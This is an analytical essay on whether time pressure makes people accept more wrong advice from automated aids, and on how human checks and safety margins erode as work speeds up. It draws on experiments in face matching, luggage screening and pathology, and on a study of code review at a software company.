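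The common claim is that haste makes people accept more of a machine's wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, for instance, treat time pressure as something that can make people use an aid less accurately. The argument for the claim has three steps:

1. People judge less accurately on their own when they are in a hurry.
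2. People in a hurry rely more on the aid.
3. People in a hurry therefore accept more of its wrong advice.

Experiments support the claims that haste lowers accuracy and, under some conditions, makes people rely more on advice. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that it makes people accept more wrong advice. Greater reliance doesn't guarantee this, because when an aid is usually right, most of the additional advice people accept will be right.

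### Accuracy without the aid

Border officers and shop assistants often have to decide whether a stranger matches a photograph. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave this task to 129 people in the United States. Participants judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed one person or two. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered once on their own, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and answered again.

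The averages Hua and colleagues report imply that first answers were right 67.6% of the time after 10 seconds, 65.5% after 5 seconds and 62.8% after 2 seconds, a total drop of about five percentage points. They also cite a study in which accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 60% when people saw the faces for 0.2 seconds instead of 2, and another in which both professional face examiners and novices did worse after 2 seconds than after 30.

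Airport baggage screening gives a similar result. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. Some had 5 seconds for each bag and others had 10. Participants uncovered the image through a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5. The drop was 9.4 points on bags that contained a weapon and 4.0 points on bags that didn't. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which counted a bag as "no weapon" if time ran out.

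The hurried screeners did worst when the weapon was in an unusual place. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons each participant saw were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people did equally well wherever the weapon was, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points less accurate when it was outside the usual quarter. If an aid is also weakest on unusual cases, hurried operators are least able to correct it when it is most likely to be wrong.

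The evidence on experts is thinner. When the pathology experts in the tumour-cell study worked without AI, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points with no time limit and 15.3 with a 10-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues found this difference just significant in a test that looked only for a decline in accuracy. A broader analysis, which also included the estimates made with AI, found no significant effect of time pressure. Over the range of time limits in these experiments, haste lowers unaided accuracy, but often by only a few percentage points.

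### Reliance under pressure

The best-known evidence that haste raises reliance comes from a simulated drone task. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets with an aid of either high or low reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. The combined performance of person and aid improved when the aid was highly reliable and suffered when it wasn't. The loss with the unreliable aid is consistent with people accepting more wrong advice when rushed, but their own judgement may also have got worse.

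A second 2009 paper, by Rice and Keller, suggested that haste can help. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, whereas people in a hurry tended to comply with it and did at least as well as the aid. Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the target was to find, and haste helped less when the target was easy. This makes sense, because a person who can spot the target quickly has little to gain from deferring to the aid.

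People may also keep following an aid's advice out of habit after the time pressure ends. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students did two sessions with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Those who had been under time pressure in the first session went on complying in the second, even when they had time to overrule the aid, and they did just as well. Complying was a good habit with that aid. An operator who picked up the habit in a busy month would presumably keep it in a quiet one, even if the aid had become less reliable, but the experiment didn't test a drop in reliability.

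In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009), sixteen people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to assign cruise missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or ask a program for a plan. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the program more often were twice as high in that scenario (uncertainty range 1.16 to 3.42 times). If half of a group would otherwise have used it, doubling the odds means that two-thirds do. Overall performance did not change significantly.

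However, the participants had to make a second plan in the hurried scenario, while in the other they only had to finish their first, so some of the extra requests for help may be due to the extra work rather than the deadline. The program's plans also always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, though they were usually not the best available. The experiment therefore shows that people asked for help more often in the hurried scenario, but it does not show that they accepted wrong advice.

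In the debriefing, several participants told Boussemart and colleagues that they should have used the program after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think straight. Haste can therefore keep people from using an aid that would help. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario accepted the program's plan as good enough and changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

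In the 2021 luggage experiment, haste did not increase dependence on the aid. The aid marked each bag as safe or dangerous before the search began and was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one missed weapon in every 60 bags. Rieger and colleagues found that people searched less of a weapon-free bag when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid, but haste did not strengthen the aid's effect on this or any other measure. Participants were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so they had good reason not to rely on it.

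In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, time pressure lowered unaided performance, a highly reliable aid offset the loss, and people with the aid searched the images less when hurried. Hua and colleagues interpret the shorter search as a sign of greater reliance. But hurried people search less even without an aid, so a shorter search indicates greater reliance only if haste shortens it more with an aid than without one.

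The experts who estimated tumour cells give the clearest evidence that haste raises reliance among professionals. On a version of the weight-of-advice measure that runs from 0 to 1, their average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. A separate analysis by Rosbach and colleagues found that, under time pressure, the weight of the AI's estimate in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The effect is modest, about the same size as the drop in reliance associated with moving up one step in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15.

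Studies of anchoring also disagree. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and others on predicting students' performance, in which people with less time stayed closer to the AI's figure. They also cite a study of consumer prices by Zong and Guo that found no effect of time pressure on anchoring. In Mosier's 2007 experiment with regional pilots, an automated first message had no more effect than any other.

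### Changed answers and disagreements

In the face-matching experiment, participants changed their answers more often when they had seen the photographs more briefly, but this may not mean they relied on the aid more. They could switch to the aid's answer only when they had first disagreed with it. If they made more mistakes and the aid was usually right, they would disagree with it more often and change more answers, even if they were no more willing to defer to it.

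This table lists the changes beside the errors people made before seeing any advice. The first column of percentages comes from the reported averages.

| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Answers changed | Changes per 100 initial errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 46 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 49 |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 48 |

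Participants changed a fifth more answers after 2 seconds than after 10, but they had also made about 15% more mistakes. The number of changes per mistake, shown in the last column, was nearly the same at every speed. This ratio is only a rough guide, because some changes were from right to wrong, but it suggests that much of the apparent rise in reliance came from extra disagreements. Hua and colleagues also say that participants had more opportunity to change their answers when they were hurried.

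If anything, these participants relied on the system too little. The researchers told them, truthfully, that it was right 92.3% of the time. Based on the published counts, it was right in about nine out of ten disagreements, yet people deferred to it in only about half. They were wrong on 21% of the pairs, but would have been wrong on less than 8% if they had always followed the system. Always following it would also have meant accepting all its mistakes, which a border agency might not tolerate.

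### Advice before or after the person's own look

The order in which people see the image and the advice may determine whether an aid compensates for having less time. In 2020, Rieger and Manzey published two luggage-screening experiments that limited participants to either 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one.

In the first experiment, people saw the aid's advice before they inspected the bag, and haste made them perform worse whether or not they had an aid. In the second, they saw the advice after inspecting the bag but before deciding, and haste hurt only the people who worked without an aid. The face-matching participants also saw the advice last, and the effect of haste on them was smaller but still present after they saw it. Before the advice, their accuracy was 4.8 points lower with 2 seconds of viewing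 than with 10. After the advice, the difference was 2.2 points.

A person who looks first has formed a judgement before the advice arrives, so the advice can correct some of the mistakes she made in her hurry. Someone who sees "no threat" first may search only until she feels she has confirmed it, so her search adds less. This explanation is plausible, but overall performance alone can't establish it, and the comparison is between two separate experiments.

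Neither experiment reproduced Rice and Keller's finding that haste improved performance. In most cases, the person and the aid together also did worse than the aid alone. As with the students' monitoring aid in the 1999 study, a good overall score doesn't mean that people resist wrong advice. Looking first also takes time, which a pilot who gets a TCAS order does not have.

### How much wrong advice gets through

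People can end up with an aid's wrong answer in two ways. They may have the right answer and give it up, or they may have made the same mistake already, in which case the aid merely confirms it. For a choice between two answers, let *h* be the operator's own accuracy on the cases that the aid gets wrong, and *y* the share of her right answers that she gives up when the aid contradicts her. The share of wrong advice that she accepts, *m* in the team error formula, is then

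m = (1 − h) + h·y

Haste can raise *m* by lowering *h*, even if the operator is no more inclined to follow the machine. It can also raise *m* without any increase in the number of right answers she gives up, as this hypothetical case of 100 wrong answers from an aid shows:

| Operator | Right at first | Gives up a right answer | Wrong from the start | Ends up with the aid's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
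| Unhurried, gives up a quarter of her right answers | 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Hurried, gives up a quarter | 60 | 15 | 40 | 55 |
| Hurried, gives up a third | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The operator in the last row defers to the advice more readily than the unhurried operator, and she lets through 50% more wrong answers. But both operators give up 20 right answers, so a researcher who counted only overturned answers would conclude that haste made no difference.

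The face-matching experiment measured answers before and after the advice, so it can separate the two routes. The simulated system gave two wrong answers in each time condition, one on a matching pair and one on a mismatched pair. The real recognition network it was based on had judged every pair correctly, but the researchers placed the wrong answers on pairs the network had found difficult. People also found these pairs difficult, and the published figures imply that they got somewhat less than half of them right before seeing the advice, compared with about two-thirds of the others. They were therefore a poorer safeguard against the system's mistakes than their overall accuracy would suggest.

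After people saw the wrong advice, their accuracy on these pairs fell by 31% of its starting value with 10 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 44% with 2. Hua and colleagues had predicted a larger fall under more time pressure. Accuracy did fall more with 5 or 2 seconds than with 10, but the difference was not statistically significant.

With 129 people and two errors, each condition yielded 258 judgements, but the person was initially right, and so could be misled, in only about 115 of them. With so few observations, a 13-point gap is near the limit of what chance alone would produce. The result doesn't confirm that haste makes people more susceptible to wrong advice, but it also gives little reason to think that it doesn't.

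People's final answers were less accurate when they were hurried, and repeated the system's mistakes more often after 2 seconds than after 10. Hua's group could not show that the advice itself did more harm under time pressure, but a border agency would care how many impostors get through, whatever the cause.

Participants switched to the system's answer more often when they were less confident in their own, but their confidence did little to help them tell good advice from bad. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched on 30% of the pairs where the system was right and 33% of those where it was wrong. When they had called it definite, they switched on 6.7% in both cases. Their confidence ratings were also fairly similar at all three speeds, although their accuracy was not. People who don't notice that haste has made them less reliable won't know when to ask for more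 time.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to oversight at a real checkpoint. The photographs disappeared before the advice appeared, so participants could check the advice only against their memory, whereas an officer can look at the faces again. The researchers had also run an earlier version with easier faces. Its results followed the predicted pattern but were not statistically significant, possibly because participants were already too accurate for the advice to help much. The researchers then switched to harder faces, so the benefit of the aid under time pressure may depend on the task being hard.

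### How often people err, and by how much

The tumour-cell study measured automation bias by counting correct estimates that were overturned by wrong advice. An estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. There were 19 such cases out of 280 without a countdown and 19 out of 280 with one, which together make up the 38 reported earlier. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but add that there may have been too few cases to detect an increase.

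The counts would also be equal if hurried experts had fewer correct judgements to lose but gave them up more readily, as in the last row of the hypothetical table. The experts' greater reliance on the AI and larger unaided errors under pressure are compatible with this, but the overturned answers alone can't confirm it. The AI's influence on which side of the 25% line experts chose didn't work out well in either condition. Experts switched to the AI's side in 67 cases, and only 29 of those switches corrected a mistake. The average estimate still came closer to the truth with AI, because an estimate can improve without crossing the line.

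The overturned estimates were further from the truth, on average, when people were hurried. The final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with a countdown, and by 19.4 in the 19 cases without one. If a slide contained 20% tumour cells, overestimates of those sizes would give about 48% and 39%. Both are on the wrong side of the line, so each would count as one overturned answer despite the difference in error.

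Whether the difference matters depends on what the estimate is for. If a laboratory only needs to know whether there are enough tumour cells for a DNA test, 39% and 48% lead to the same mistake. But if doctors use the figure to judge how much cancer is left after treatment, the larger error is worse. The size of the error also matters for fuel, because leaving a crew 20 minutes short of its reserve is worse than leaving it 2 minutes short.

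Rosbach and colleagues take the larger errors as a sign that haste worsens automation bias, but the evidence for this is weak. Errors varied so much from case to case that the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, if we treat the 38 cases as independent. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and the researchers did not test it for significance. There is much stronger evidence that hurried experts gave the AI's figure more weight, which is a reason to expect larger errors when that figure is far off.

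### Why the results differ

Some of these experiments set tighter time limits than others. Earlier studies cited by Hua's group found that unhurried people take 5 to 6 seconds to compare two faces, so a 2-second limit gave them less than half that time, and a 10-second limit hardly constrained them. The 2021 screeners who had 10 seconds took about 3 seconds on average when they found a weapon and about 6.5 seconds when there was none. A 5-second limit therefore left enough time for most bags with weapons but cut short searches of bags without them. Rieger and colleagues suggest that Rice's experiments used much tighter limits, which may simply have forced people to depend on the aid.

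The aids also differed in how well they performed compared with their users. It is reasonable to rely more on an aid when haste makes one's own judgement worse than the aid's. The facial recognition system was far better than its users at every speed, and the 95% aid in the follow-up to Rice and Keller's work was far better than at least those users who had no time to look properly. In the 2021 luggage experiment, people working alone were slightly more accurate than the aid. By this reasoning, some of the extra reliance that researchers observe under time pressure isn't a bias. To identify the part that is, they have to give hurried people an aid that is worse than they are. Rice's unreliable aid in the drone task came closest to meeting that condition, and haste made the results worse.

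Most participants were novices, who had no professional habits to fall back on and risked nothing by being wrong. The pathology experts are the main exception, and they too relied more on the AI when hurried. But they worked against a countdown on each image, whereas time pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting. Hua's group make the same point about passport control, where reported targets are 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger. They cite research in which a time budget for the whole task harmed performance more than a limit on each item. Such a budget is flexible, like a production quota, but it also lets people fall behind and then rush. None of these experiments tested a whole-task budget with an aid giving the answers.

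The hardest of these problems to fix is that wrong advice is rare. Researchers would need about 215 judgements per condition in which the person starts out right and the aid is wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 31% to 44% in the share of right answers that people give up. The face-matching experiment had roughly 115. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% would take nearly 1,500. Researchers could make the aid wrong more often, but participants would then be using a worse aid and would probably notice. If the aid were wrong once in 1,000 cases, as a safety-critical one might be, a participant could finish an experiment without seeing a mistake.

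## How margins shrink as work speeds up

A laboratory experiment on time pressure lasts an hour or two, and the researcher decides how many seconds each participant gets. At work, managers, customers and the operators themselves set the pace, and they can raise it a little every few months. Operators who easily had time to check an aid's advice when it was introduced may no longer have time two years later, although nobody proposed that they stop checking.

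### Erosion, trades, lapses and lost skill

Margin erosion is a lasting reduction in a safety margin that nobody explicitly decided to make. Organisations also trade margin for output deliberately. For example, aviation authorities used to require 2,000 feet of vertical separation between airliners above 29,000 feet, and later halved it so that more aircraft could fly at efficient altitudes. They required better altitude-keeping equipment and monitored the results. Because they made the change openly, anyone who disagreed with it knew what to object to.

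Safety margins erode when a lapse becomes routine, as when a whole shift of controllers stops listening to read-backs (pilots' repetitions of instructions) on busy afternoons. A controller who fails to listen once has the full margin again on the next call. Loss of skill is a change in the person, but it can also reduce the margin. A pilot who used to diagnose a fault in 15 seconds and now takes 25 has 10 seconds less to spare, with the same aircraft and deadline.

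The harder case is a manager who raises a target from 20 cases an hour to 60. She chose the pace, but perhaps not its effect on the checks. If she saw and accepted an estimate of how many more errors would get through, she traded accuracy for speed. If nobody made that estimate, the check eroded, even though the new target is in writing.

### Pressure from cost and workload

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of how this happens. He describes work as moving within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unbearable workload, and loss of control, beyond which accidents happen. Managers push away from economic failure and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move work towards the accident boundary.

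Rasmussen compares day-to-day variations in how people work to the random movements of gas molecules. A single shortcut may make the work safer or more dangerous, but two steady pressures shift the average toward danger. Safety campaigns counter this shift, but he thinks they work only while someone keeps them going.

Backup protections make the drift hard to notice. When a system has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect, so how close one person is to an accident depends on which defences others have already breached. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions about the ship's stability, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and crew working patterns. People in different departments had made these decisions at different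 times, and none of them could see how they all fitted together. He thinks that if someone had prevented the final mistake, another mistake would very likely have caused an accident later. This is plausible but almost impossible to test.

Rasmussen also warns that extra margin may not last, because people adapt to it. If a redesign moves normal work further from the boundary but makes the loss of control more abrupt, it can make the system less safe.

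*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer model that reproduces the drift in a variety of scenarios. The pressures Rasmussen described can therefore produce drift under the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't measure how many real organisations drift, or how fast.

### Shortcuts, higher targets and a moving standard

Hollnagel (2013), a critic of the word "complacency", describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off that individuals make in *The ETTO Principle*, a presentation on air traffic management. He says people almost always have to balance the time they spend preparing an action against the time they spend doing it. Too much preparation leaves too little time to act, and too little leads to poor or wrong actions.

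His example from the approach to Frankfurt shows why people take shortcuts. A controller's call takes about 4.7 seconds in standard wording and about 3 seconds in a chattier version that omits several prescribed words. Each arrival needs about 14 calls, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If every call were as long as the one in the example and all went out on one frequency, the standard wording would take up 55 minutes of the hour and the chattier version 35, not counting pilots' readbacks. At that traffic level, a controller who followed the rules to the letter could hardly do the job.

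Hollnagel calls such trade-offs normal and necessary, and says that making one is never wrong in itself. His list of common shortcuts includes "Normally OK, no need to check" and the belief that someone else has checked or will check. With a decision aid, the operator may assume that the software has dealt with the unusual cases, while its designers assume that the operator will.

The trade-off explains why people cut corners but not why they would cut more each year. David Woods, an American researcher on complex systems, offers a reason in his law of stretched systems, which Resilience Foundations presents in *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*. According to the law, every system operates at its capacity, and people use any improvement to work harder and faster.

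Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases an hour, or one every 180 seconds, and a proper check takes 150. She has 30 seconds to spare. An aid then cuts the proper check to 90 seconds:

| Cases an hour with the aid | Seconds per case | Spare time after a 90-second check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 90 seconds |
| 30 | 120 | 30 seconds |
| 40 | 90 | None |
| 60 | 60 | 30 seconds short |

Her employer could raise output by half and still leave her as much spare time as she had before the aid. According to Woods's law, it will raise output further. Some organisations don't, so the law isn't universal, but it describes a common temptation.

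The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how people come to accept the result. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years about damage to the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they made repeated fixes that seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. At each review, managers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted last time, so the standard shifted gradually without anyone noticing how far.

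*Challenger* is a borderline case of erosion because NASA's managers formally reviewed and accepted the O-ring risk before each launch. They approved each departure from the original standard but did not decide whether the total departure was acceptable.

### Practice that the machine takes over

Faster work can also erode the skills of the person who is supposed to catch errors. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who want to remove the unreliable human operator still leave that operator the tasks they can't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than usual, but the operator has less because she has been watching rather than controlling.

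Bainbridge described several things operators lose when they supervise a process instead of controlling it by hand. Their manual timing gets worse, so a once-skilled operator may make the process swing back and forth while trying to steady it. They find it harder to recall what they know about the plant, since people remember best what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but a supervisor who has to take over suddenly must act with much less information.

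Tests of human checking in an aid's first year can be misleading, because the people tested trained without the aid. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

If a computer decides faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should decide whether to accept the result. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her argument is strongest for split-second control. A slower person can still catch a wrong answer that is easy to recognise, such as a recommendation to use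 a closed runway.

Some evidence, including the fall in colonoscopy detection rates, suggests that people lose skill when they use AI aids. MIT News reported in June 2026 on 67 people who judged news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week they did about 15% worse without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may similarly become worse at noticing what is missing, but it does not measure this effect.

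### From saved time to a lower standard

Put together, these accounts suggest that faster work erodes the human check in the following way:

1. The aid saves time on each case.
2. The organisation uses the saved time for more cases.
3. Operators check each case less.
4. The aid is usually right, so skipped checks rarely cause harm that anyone notices.
5. Managers come to plan for the lower level of checking, and the next increase in speed starts from there.

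In a hypothetical example, an aid is wrong 5% of the time. Operators accept 20% of its wrong advice when they handle 20 cases an hour, and 60% when they handle 60 cases an hour. The table separates the effect of more cases from the effect of weaker checks.

| Cases an hour | Wrong advice an hour | Share of wrong advice accepted | Accepted errors an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 60 | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
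| 20 | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 60 | 3 | 60% | 1.8 |

Accepted errors per hour rise ninefold, because there are three times as many cases and the checks let through three times the share of errors. To return to 0.2 accepted errors an hour at the faster pace, the organisation would need an aid that is wrong only about 0.56% of the time.

The ninefold figure applies only if there is always more work to do. With a fixed 1,200 cases, the faster operators finish in 20 hours instead of 60 and accept 36 errors instead of 12, three times as many. The jump from 20% to 60% in the share of errors accepted is also larger than any that the experiments on haste have established. If the share rose only to 27%, the faster operators would accept 0.81 errors an hour, and most of the increase would come from handling more cases per hour.

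The evidence that aids save time is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on programmers. It cites controlled experiments in which AI tools made people 21% to 56% faster on isolated tasks, and a study in which experienced developers were 19% slower with them. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

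Organisations often plan to spend saved time on output. Knowledge at Wharton describes an "efficiency trap" in which AI keeps raising performance standards, though this is commentary. Hollnagel's slides give a firmer example. They list the goals of SESAR, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, as three times the capacity at half the cost, with safety ten times better. If that meant a tenth of the accidents per flight, three times as many flights would still have 70% fewer accidents in total. Higher output therefore doesn't have to reduce safety, but the risk per flight has to fall enough to offset the extra flights.

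The kind of help an AI gives may affect how much people keep checking its advice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his experiments on different kinds of AI assistance. Help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time than help that supported deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. These experiments come close to testing the argument directly because they connect early efficiency with later misses. But the essay gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so we can't tell from it how large the loss was.

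Operators rarely suffer for a skipped check. One of Hollnagel's slides retells a 1931 report about a man who lost his thumb to a circular saw. He had previously pushed boards past the blade by hand about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury. That record was compatible with a risk of up to 1 in 500 per cut, or an average of one accident every 25 working days. An office worker can wait even longer for feedback. If she accepts 1.8 errors an hour, works 2,000 hours a year, and one accepted error in 10,000 causes visible harm, she would wait nearly three years on average for the first visible harm.

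Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* points out that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as the AI's errors become rarer. For example, a worker might value the effort of each check at 10 cents and always catch the error when she checks. A bonus of $2 per catch would repay her if 5% of the advice were wrong, but the bonus would have to be $100 if the error rate were one in 1,000.

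The claim that organisations start to plan around a lower standard has the least evidence. Most of that evidence comes from histories of disasters such as *Challenger*, and few researchers have followed an ordinary organisation long enough to watch this happen.

### A company that doubled its code output

He and colleagues studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The chief would measure output in pull requests, the bundles of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

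Submissions per developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level in April 2026. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI alone raised them to 1.46 times that level. The company's total submissions grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its level then, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

The share of submissions that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 submissions the company used to receive:

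| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Together, the reviewers commented on more submissions than before, but they couldn't keep up, and about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

The share of submissions that reversed an earlier change declined slightly even though those reviews were missing, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written submission with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the reviews had been catching many serious faults, reversals should have increased. This counts against the idea that less human checking quickly leads to worse results. The old reviews may have caught little, or the automated reviewers may have caught much of the same.

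He and colleagues caution that reversals and quick fixes don't capture faults that surface later, service failures, or code that becomes hard to maintain. Even if the share of reversals stays constant, their number roughly triples when the volume triples. An AI reviewer may also miss the mistakes that an AI author makes.

Part of the change was a deliberate trade-off: late in the period, the company began sending some submissions through AI review and automatic approval. The fall in written comments looks more like unintended erosion, since the target covered output, not how carefully people reviewed it. When the researchers compared submissions by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were no less likely than others to get a human review, so trust in AI doesn't seem to have led reviewers to approve them without checking.

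*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider survey of public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on submissions with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the others. The fall on the others suggests general overload, although some of that code may have come from AI that left no trace. About 80% of submissions without traceable AI use still received a formal human review, as in 2024, so a manager who tracked only that figure would have missed the decline in comments.

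### Unstable approaches that end in a landing

In aviation, an approach must be stable by 1,000 or 500 feet, so crews who continue an unstable approach below that height are giving up a safety margin. The Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that 3% to 4% of airline approaches are unstable and that crews go around, meaning they break off the approach and climb away, in only about 3% of those. Out of 100,000 approaches, about 3,500 would be unstable, and crews would abandon roughly 100 of them.

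Nearly all crews that break the go-around rule land safely, so they usually learn that nothing happens, which fits the claim that skipped checks go unpunished. However, the figure measures only the level of compliance. It does not show whether compliance has fallen or whether automation plays a part. Some crews may also have been slightly fast at 1,000 feet and corrected it well before landing, and a go-around has risks of its own. The rule may be stricter than necessary, in which case pilots have in practice replaced it with a looser one that nobody has tested.

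### Safer flying and the problem of hindsight

Fatal accidents per flight fell greatly over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. Hollnagel's slides give the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight as 1 in 7 million. Engines, radar, training and weather forecasts also improved, so the decline can't all be due to automation, but it does show that automation doesn't have to make a system less safe overall.

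Some aids add margin. A terrain warning alerts a crew to a mountain they haven't seen, and crews aren't expected to handle more flights because they have it. Aviation also sets numerical minimums for several of its margins. If a busy controller lets two aircraft come within 4 nautical miles of each other when the minimum is 5, radar records show it. But no instrument records how carefully a pilot or traffic manager read a recommendation. An industry can therefore have fewer accidents every year while its human checks weaken, provided its other protections improve faster.

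A more serious objection is that Rasmussen's evidence is open to hindsight bias. He drew on court reports about the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, and anyone who starts from a disaster and looks back will find shortcuts. Hollnagel argues that the same everyday adjustments produce both successes and failures, but people seldom investigate the successes. If safe ferry companies in 1987 had equally rushed crews and crowded ships, those conditions explain less about the Zeebrugge capsizing than they seem to.

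Dekker and Hollnagel objected that no evidence could prove complacency false, and drift is also open to this objection. A believer can always say that an organisation without accidents hasn't reached the boundary yet. Testing the claim requires choosing a margin and a way to measure it before the work speeds up, then checking whether it shrinks. The software study meets much of this standard, and its results were mixed, since the checks thinned but the available signs of harm did not increase.

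### Signs of erosion before an accident

Rasmussen recommended identifying the boundaries of safe operation and making them visible to the people doing the work. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a large margin that shrinks unpredictably. For a human check, one such boundary is the minimum time needed to do it properly. An organisation can measure how long proper checks take, including the slow ones, and count the cases in which operators had less time than that.

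A fall from 6% to 3% in the override rate, which many organisations would look at first, could mean either that the aid has improved or that the checking has deteriorated. In the first section's example, the hurried checker overrides about 3% of the advice from an aid that is wrong 5% of the time. A careful checker would also override about 3% if the aid were wrong only 1.25% of the time.

An organisation can tell these apart by planting errors, because it then knows which advice is wrong. Planting about 23 errors before a change of pace and 23 after would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share accepted from 20% to 60%. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take nearly 300 each time, so small teams would notice only large increases. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a broader method, Joint Activity Testing, which measures how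 people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly. Testing the same people without the AI would show whether their skill is fading.

Records of ordinary work can also help show, with little extra work, whether safety margins are shrinking. Useful measures include the share of approvals made without comment, the time spent on cases where the evidence conflicts, and the share of unstable landing approaches that end in a go-around. Any of these can change for harmless reasons, so several changing together would be more worrying than one alone. Managers also need to compare each measure with a fixed starting value, because one that falls by 5% every quarter looks almost steady from one quarter to the next but falls by 46% over three years.

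## Human approval as a safeguard when time is short

Organisations worried about a machine's mistakes often require a person to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. Amazon, for example, has reportedly told its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Such a rule is easy to write, and it is easy to audit because every decision is recorded with the name of the person who approved it.

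The argument that approval makes the machine safe has four steps:

1. The machine sometimes recommends something harmful.
2. Nothing happens until a person approves the recommendation.
3. The person rejects most of the harmful recommendations.
4. Most of the machine's mistakes therefore do no harm.

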